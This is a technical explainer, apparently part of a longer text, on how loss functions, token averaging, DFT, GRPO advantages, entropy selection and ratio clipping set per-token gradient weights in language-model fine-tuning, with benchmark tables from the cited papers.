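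Changing the loss function can make the effect of example weights permanent. Zhai and colleagues describe a loss that falls as a power of the margin instead of exponentially. In the simplified model with two separate parameters, a loss of 1/Δ at large margins makes each margin grow as the cube root of weight times training time. An example with ten times the weight keeps a margin about 2.15 times as large, however long training lasts.

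Another option is to change the logits during training. Adding a constant to a class's logit only shifts the margin, so its effect fades like that of an explicit weight. Dividing the logits of different classes by different temperatures changes the ratio between their margins, which still affects the final boundary after the network has fitted all the training data.

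## Token weights in language-model fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

A language model makes a prediction for every token, so each token is a training example with its own logit gradient. Under cross-entropy, a token with probability p_y has an L1 weight of 2(1 − p_y), as an image would. But sequences differ in length, so a token's weight also depends on how the training code averages over tokens and sequences.

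### Averaging over tokens or over sequences

Suppose a batch contains one answer of 100 tokens and another of 900. Averaging over tokens multiplies every token's loss by 1/1,000, so the long answer has nine times the total weight of the short one. Averaging over sequences takes the mean within each answer, then the mean of the two results. This multiplies each token's loss by 1/200 in the short answer and by 1/1,800 in the long one. The two answers have equal total weight, but a token in the short answer has nine times the weight of a token in the long one.

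These multipliers are explicit weights, and they can outweigh the implicit ones. A token with p_y = 0.5 has an L1 weight of 1.0, and a token with p_y = 0.1 has a weight of 1.8. If the first token is in the short answer and the second is in the long one, averaging over sequences gives them effective weights of 0.005 and 0.001.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that many open-source reinforcement learning programs divide the loss by the length of the answer, although the formula they are meant to follow does not. It suggests that the practice comes from pretraining, where the code packs text into blocks of one fixed length, so dividing by length gives every token the same weight.

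### Dynamic fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on example answers, normally with cross-entropy. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, proposed dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which multiplies each token's loss by the model's own probability for that token:

ℓ = −sg(p_y) · log p_y

Here sg means "stop-gradient": the training code treats the probability in front as a constant. The logit gradient is therefore

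δ = p_y · (p − e_y)

and its L1 norm is 2p_y(1 − p_y), the weight curve of mean absolute error. DFT and the loss 1 − p_y have different values but the same gradient. A token with p_y = 0.01 gets a hundredth of its weight under cross-entropy, while one with p_y = 0.9 keeps nine tenths.

Without the stop-gradient, the factor in front of p − e_y would be p_y(1 + log p_y). This factor is negative when p_y is below about 0.37, so training would make those tokens even less likely.

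The weight curve explains what DFT changes better than Wu and colleagues' derivation, which rewrites fine-tuning as reinforcement learning. In their version, the model writes its own answers and gets a reward only when one matches the reference exactly, and the reward is divided by the answer's probability. They attribute very large gradients on unlikely answers to this division. But fine-tuning takes its answers from a dataset instead of sampling them. In the rewritten form, the division only cancels out how rarely the model would produce the reference answer, and the L1 weight under cross-entropy never exceeds 2. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) justifies DFT differently, by proving that it optimises a tighter lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective than cross-entropy does if the model's probabilities for the example answers vary.

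The gains in mathematics were large. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 100,000 problems with worked solutions. The table gives their average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Cross-entropy | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
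| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

On some harder benchmarks, training with cross-entropy lowered the models' scores. The smaller Qwen model's score on olympiad problems fell from 15.9% to 12.6% with cross-entropy and rose to 27.1% with DFT.

The weights have to apply to single tokens. When Wu and colleagues multiplied the loss by the probability of the whole answer, the smaller Qwen model stayed at 15.8%. An answer of 200 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each has a total probability of less than one in a billion, so hardly any gradient remains. Using the geometric mean of the token probabilities avoids this, but the model still reached only 17.2%.

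DFT did not improve accuracy on factual questions. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, accuracy rose from 31.2% to 36.6% with cross-entropy but fell to 30.1% with DFT. A model that doesn't know a fact gives the correct answer a low probability, and DFT then removes most of the gradient that would have taught the model that fact.

### When plain cross-entropy wins

Li and colleagues, whose rule gives the weight curve of any loss that depends only on p_y, tested how far this pattern extends. They compared cross-entropy with the loss 1 − p_y on tasks that the models already knew well, partly or hardly at all. They measured prior knowledge by the average probability that a model gave to the tokens of the training answers before fine-tuning. The last two columns of the table show accuracy after fine-tuning.

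| Task | Model | Average probability | Cross-entropy | 1 − p_y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Medical questions | Llama-3.1-8B | about 0.5 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Reading words drawn in text characters | Qwen2.5-7B | about 0.01 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

Cross-entropy clearly performed best on the last task, which the models had probably never seen in pretraining. On that task, fine-tuning the Qwen model with the 1 − p_y loss lowered the similarity score between its answers and the correct ones from 45 to 10. Li and colleagues attribute this to the loss reinforcing predictions to which the model already assigns high probability, which are mostly wrong on an unfamiliar task.

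Cross-entropy also gave better results when Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were fine-tuned to follow instructions in languages with little training data. On general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did better with cross-entropy, but a 14-billion-parameter one did better with 1 − p_y. In mathematics, the advantage of 1 − p_y grew steadily from 3 to 32 billion parameters.

Most of the gain on familiar tasks seems to come from ignoring the least likely tokens rather than from the exact shape of the curve. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 38.2% when trained with cross-entropy that skipped tokens with p_y below 0.2, slightly more than with the loss 1 − p_y. With the 1.5-billion-parameter version, Li and colleagues traced much of the damage from ordinary cross-entropy to the least likely tenth of the tokens.

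Li and colleagues also varied the exponent in generalised cross-entropy, a loss that changes gradually from cross-entropy at an exponent of 0 to 1 − p_y at an exponent of 1. In mathematics, accuracy rose until the exponent was near 1 and then stayed level up to 10. On the unfamiliar puzzles, the best exponent was 0.1, the lowest they tried, and accuracy collapsed as the exponent approached 1. It therefore makes sense to check the probabilities the model assigns to the training answers before choosing a loss. This check can mislead if the model is confidently wrong, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

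*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes a newer method, token-adaptive loss reweighting, that makes this adjustment automatically. It gives each token a weight proportional to exp(−ℓ/τ), where ℓ is the token's loss and τ is the median loss in the batch. Since ℓ = −log p_y, this equals p_y raised to the power 1/τ. When the median loss is 0.25, the exponent is 4 and unlikely tokens lose nearly all their weight. When the median loss is 4.6, which is the loss of a token at p_y = 0.01, the exponent is only 0.22 and training stays close to cross-entropy.

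All these curves share a weakness with the ones for mislabeled images. The same survey warns that neither probability nor loss can tell a difficult reasoning step from a noisy token. Entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary, adds some information:

H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

When the model gives the target token a probability of 0.05, the L1 weight is 1.9 however the remaining probability is distributed. If one other token has the remaining 0.95, the entropy is 0.2 and the model is confident in that token. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 20 tokens, including the target, the entropy is 3.0 and the model is uncertain. *PriFT* (2026) describes entropy-adaptive fine-tuning, which reduces the target token's weight in the first case and keeps it in the second.

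### GRPO and the advantage

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the training text. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives every token in an answer the same advantage A, which is the answer's reward standardised within the group. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

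For a token that the model wrote with probability π, the logit gradient at the first update is A(p − e_y), where y is the token written. Its L1 norm is

2|A|(1 − π)

With one correct answer in eight, the advantages are again 2.65 for the correct answer and −0.38 for each wrong one. A token with π = 0.9 in the correct answer therefore has the same weight, 0.53, as a token with π = 0.3 in a wrong answer.

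Advantages can be positive or negative, so the choice of average can also change how much weight goes to rewarding correct answers and how much to penalising wrong ones. For example, if two correct answers have 100 tokens each and an advantage of 1, and two wrong answers have 300 tokens each and an advantage of −1, averaging over tokens gives the wrong answers 75% of the total weight. Averaging over sequences gives the two groups equal weight, but each token in a wrong answer then counts only a third as much as one in a correct answer. Per token, sequence averaging therefore rewards short correct answers more and penalises long wrong ones less.

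Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) suggest a compromise in *Balanced Aggregation*. They average over tokens separately within the correct and the wrong answers, then weight the two averages by the number of answers in each group. They trained two models on two sets of mathematics problems and averaged the accuracies on six benchmarks. Averaging over tokens reached a higher peak accuracy than averaging over sequences in three of the four comparisons, but its final accuracy was lower in three. The compromise had the highest final accuracy in three of the four, by 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points.

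### Why unlikely tokens dominate the update

Yang and colleagues argue that the factor 1 − π causes a different imbalance. They take their limits on the logit gradient's L2 norm, roughly 1 − π and 1.41(1 − π), and extend them down through the network. Let w be the factor by which GRPO multiplies the token's gradient, which is usually close to A, and let V be the size of the vocabulary. The norm of the gradient at the output of layer l is then at least

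c_(l+1) · … · c_L · |w| · √(V/(V−1)) · (1 − π)

and at most

d_(l+1) · … · d_L · |w| · √2 · (1 − π)

The constants come from assuming that, for every token, the singular values of each layer's Jacobian (the derivatives of the layer's outputs with respect to its inputs) lie between two positive numbers, c and d. Each layer therefore multiplies the gradient's norm by at least c and at most d.

The assumption's upper limit holds at the output head of an ordinary language model, but its lower limit does not. The head maps some nonzero logit gradients to zero, so no positive c can hold for all of them. Yang and colleagues, however, say that the assumption is not restrictive.

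The two limits are also far apart in a deep network. If d were only 1.2 times c in each of 28 layers, the upper constant would be about 165 times the lower one, so the bound could not guarantee that a token with π = 0.01 has a larger gradient than one with π = 0.99. The bound also covers only activation gradients, not parameter gradients, which depend on each layer's inputs as well.

The measurements are more persuasive. Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. They sorted the tokens into four groups by probability π and found that the gradient norm over all parameters was roughly proportional to 1 − π.

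They then took a single SGD step using only tokens with a probability below 0.25. The probabilities of tokens in all four groups changed in much the same way as in a full update. A step using only tokens above 0.75 gave a very different pattern. Tokens above 0.75 even changed more in the step that used only tokens below 0.25 than in the step that used only tokens above 0.75. In a full update, slightly fewer than half of the tokens above 0.75 with a positive advantage became more likely, although the update was meant to raise the probability of all of them.

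Training still needs the likely tokens. When Yang and colleagues left them out for a whole training run, the model performed much worse than with ordinary GRPO. They therefore tried two ways of protecting the likely tokens from the influence of the unlikely ones.

Advantage reweighting multiplies each token's advantage by

απ + 1 − α

With α = 0.3, the value used for the puzzles, the multiplier is 0.715 for a token with π = 0.05 and 0.985 for one with π = 0.95. This reduces the ratio of the first token's logit gradient to the second's from 19 to about 14. At α = 1 the multiplier would be π, as in DFT.

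The other method, Lopti, splits the tokens at a probability of π = 0.5 and updates the unlikely ones first. If this step wrongly lowers the probability of a likely token from a correct answer, that token's 1 − π grows, so it gets a larger correction in the next step. Updating the likely tokens first gave worse results than ordinary GRPO, and training collapsed after the fourth pass through the data. Lopti takes more computation because it needs two rounds of updates.

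On the puzzles, reweighting improved a 3-billion-parameter model's performance by 35.9% relative to GRPO, Lopti by 38.5%, and both together by 46.2%. The gap was widest on the hardest puzzles. In mathematics, the gains were about one point. On one of the two training sets, the average score rose from 39.0 to 40.0 with reweighting and to 39.6 with Lopti. On the other, it rose from 39.8 to 41.1 with reweighting and to 40.7 with Lopti. Yang and colleagues used only one random seed, so the mathematics results could be partly due to chance.

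### Training on high-entropy tokens alone

A month later, *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) seemed to recommend the opposite. It measured the entropy at more than a million positions in answers from a Qwen3 model. Entropy was below 0.01 at just over half of these positions and above 0.672 at only 20%. High-entropy positions often held words that set the direction of the argument, such as "however", "suppose" and "since". Tokens at low-entropy positions mostly completed a word, a formula or a piece of code.

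They then trained with gradients from only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. The baseline was DAPO, a version of GRPO that averages over tokens. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | All tokens | Highest-entropy 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6 | 70.7 |

Training the 8-billion-parameter model on the other 80% made it much worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that the high-entropy tokens help the model explore different lines of reasoning, and that larger models benefit more because they have the capacity to use them.

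The logit gradients make it less surprising that most tokens can be left out. If two tokens share all the probability at a position with an entropy of 0.01, the more likely one has a probability of about 0.9987 and an L1 weight of 0.0026 per unit of advantage, so leaving it out removes very little gradient.

The conflict with Yang and colleagues is partial. Tokens at high-entropy positions tend to have low probabilities, so one study gives more weight to many of the tokens that the other down-weights. But a low-entropy position occasionally produces a very unlikely token, whose L1 weight is close to 2. Selecting by entropy discards these tokens, although they have the largest logit gradients.

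### How clipping can reverse the order

*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) attributes the conflict to a difference in training settings. Yang and colleagues made two gradient updates on each batch of the model's answers before generating new ones, whereas Wang and colleagues made sixteen. By the later updates, the model has changed since it wrote the answers.

GRPO allows for this by multiplying each token's gradient by the ratio r of its current probability to its probability when the model wrote it. It also limits how far a batch of answers can push a token. If the advantage is positive and r has risen above an upper limit, typically 1.2, the token's gradient becomes zero. The same happens if the advantage is negative and r has fallen below a lower limit, typically 0.8. This is ratio clipping, not gradient clipping. The token's coefficient at its own logit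 is then approximately

(1 − π) · r · A · I

where π is the probability at the time of writing and I is 0 if clipping removes the token and 1 otherwise.

Suppose two tokens have an advantage of 1, and the first update raises both of their logits by 0.3.

| | Rare token | Common token |
|---|---|---|
| Probability when written | 0.010 | 0.900 |
| Coefficient at the first update | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Probability after the update | 0.0135 | 0.924 |
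| Ratio r | 1.35 | 1.03 |
| Coefficient at the second update | 0 | 0.10 |

The rare token starts with ten times the coefficient of the common one, but it stops contributing to the gradient once the ratio of its new probability to its old one passes 1.2. The common token's ratio cannot pass 1.2, because its old probability is above 0.83 and its new one would have to exceed 1.

The paper assumes that an update changes the logits by uncorrelated random amounts with zero mean and equal variance. For small changes, the variance of a token's ratio is then proportional to (1 − π)². In a sample of 54,173 tokens, the fitted exponent was 1.90 ± 0.14, close to the predicted 2. The ratios of rare tokens therefore spread much more widely, so clipping is more likely to remove those tokens.

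Calculating the average coefficient at each probability requires stronger assumptions. The paper assumes that the ratio has a log-normal distribution and that the advantage increases linearly with the logarithm of the ratio, without any noise. The second assumption doesn't hold in GRPO, where all the tokens in an answer have the same advantage whatever their ratios, but the paper uses it as a simplification to make the formula solvable.

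The formula doesn't guarantee that common tokens ever get a larger average coefficient than rare ones. The paper reports a numerical check in which they do, with clipping limits of 0.8 and 1.2 and the same link between advantage and ratio for every token. But with those settings, the formula gives a token at π = 0.1 a larger average coefficient than one at π = 0.9, however widely the ratios spread. Clipping reduces the rare token's average too slowly to outweigh the factor 1 − π. For the common token to have the larger average, the link between advantage and ratio would have to be much weaker for rare tokens.

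The evidence for a reversal is therefore empirical. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics with GRPO and tracked the gradient norms of rare and common tokens. While the model was still close to the one that had written the answers, rare tokens had much larger gradients than common ones. As it moved away, the contribution of rare tokens fell sharply and common tokens contributed most. The researchers caution that these norms are computed over all the parameters and so don't test the formula directly.

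They also found that clipping mostly removed tokens with both low probability and low entropy. This helps explain how selecting by entropy could work with many updates per batch, because it keeps high-entropy tokens that aren't clipped and drops improbable, low-entropy tokens that would soon be clipped anyway.

### Testing the remedies in both settings

If the number of updates explains the conflict, holding back rare tokens should help with two updates and selecting high-entropy tokens should help with sixteen. The same paper tested both methods with both numbers of updates on arithmetic puzzles, questions about tables, and mathematics problems.

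| Task and model size | Updates per batch | DAPO | Rare tokens held back | High-entropy tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, 3 billion | 2 | 73.3 | 65.8 | 70.6 |
| Puzzles, 3 billion | 16 | 74.4 | 57.4 | 73.8 |
| Tables, 3 billion | 2 | 44.3 | 45.5 | 45.0 |
| Tables, 3 billion | 16 | 44.0 | 43.3 | 43.5 |
| Tables, 7 billion | 2 | 68.4 | 68.9 | 64.3 |
| Tables, 7 billion | 16 | 65.8 | 66.6 | 61.8 |
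| Mathematics, 7 billion | 2 | 38.7 | 33.4 | 35.4 |
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 16 | 36.0 | 26.5 | 35.0 |

The results support only part of the explanation. Limiting the influence of rare tokens performed worse relative to DAPO in three of the four comparisons when the number of updates rose to sixteen. But even with two updates, it beat DAPO only on questions about tables. Selecting high-entropy tokens never beat DAPO with sixteen updates, where it was supposed to work. Model size may be the reason, since Wang and colleagues found clear gains only at 14 and 32 billion parameters. The sixteen-update runs also used minibatches a quarter as large, so noisier gradients may explain some of the differences.

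The paper's own method, ACPO, sorts tokens into five groups by probability and sets wider clipping limits for groups whose ratios vary more, so that it clips fewer rare tokens. It beat DAPO in all eight comparisons. In mathematics, it scored 39.9 with two updates and 38.7 with sixteen.

### Gradient norm before and after clipping

A token's gradient norm before clipping can be a very poor guide to its contribution to the update. In one experiment, switching clipping off increased the norm of the total gradient to about 200 times its usual size. A few tokens with extreme ratios would have dominated the update, although they contribute nothing when clipping is on.

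Clipping can also change the direction of an update while barely changing its length. The ordinary clipped gradient had almost the same norm as one calculated from all the answers in a single step, before the model had changed, but their main directions differed by an average of 47 degrees.

The share of tokens that clipping removes depends on the algorithm. GSPO, a relative of GRPO, calculates one ratio for a whole answer and clips all its tokens together, so a token can lose its gradient because of other tokens in the answer. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), GSPO removes a much larger share of tokens than GRPO does.

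Ranking tokens by 1 − π, using their probabilities at generation, therefore describes their contributions only to the first update. Tracking later contributions requires recalculating the current probability, the ratio and the clipping indicator at every step, and including the multiplier from averaging over tokens or sequences.
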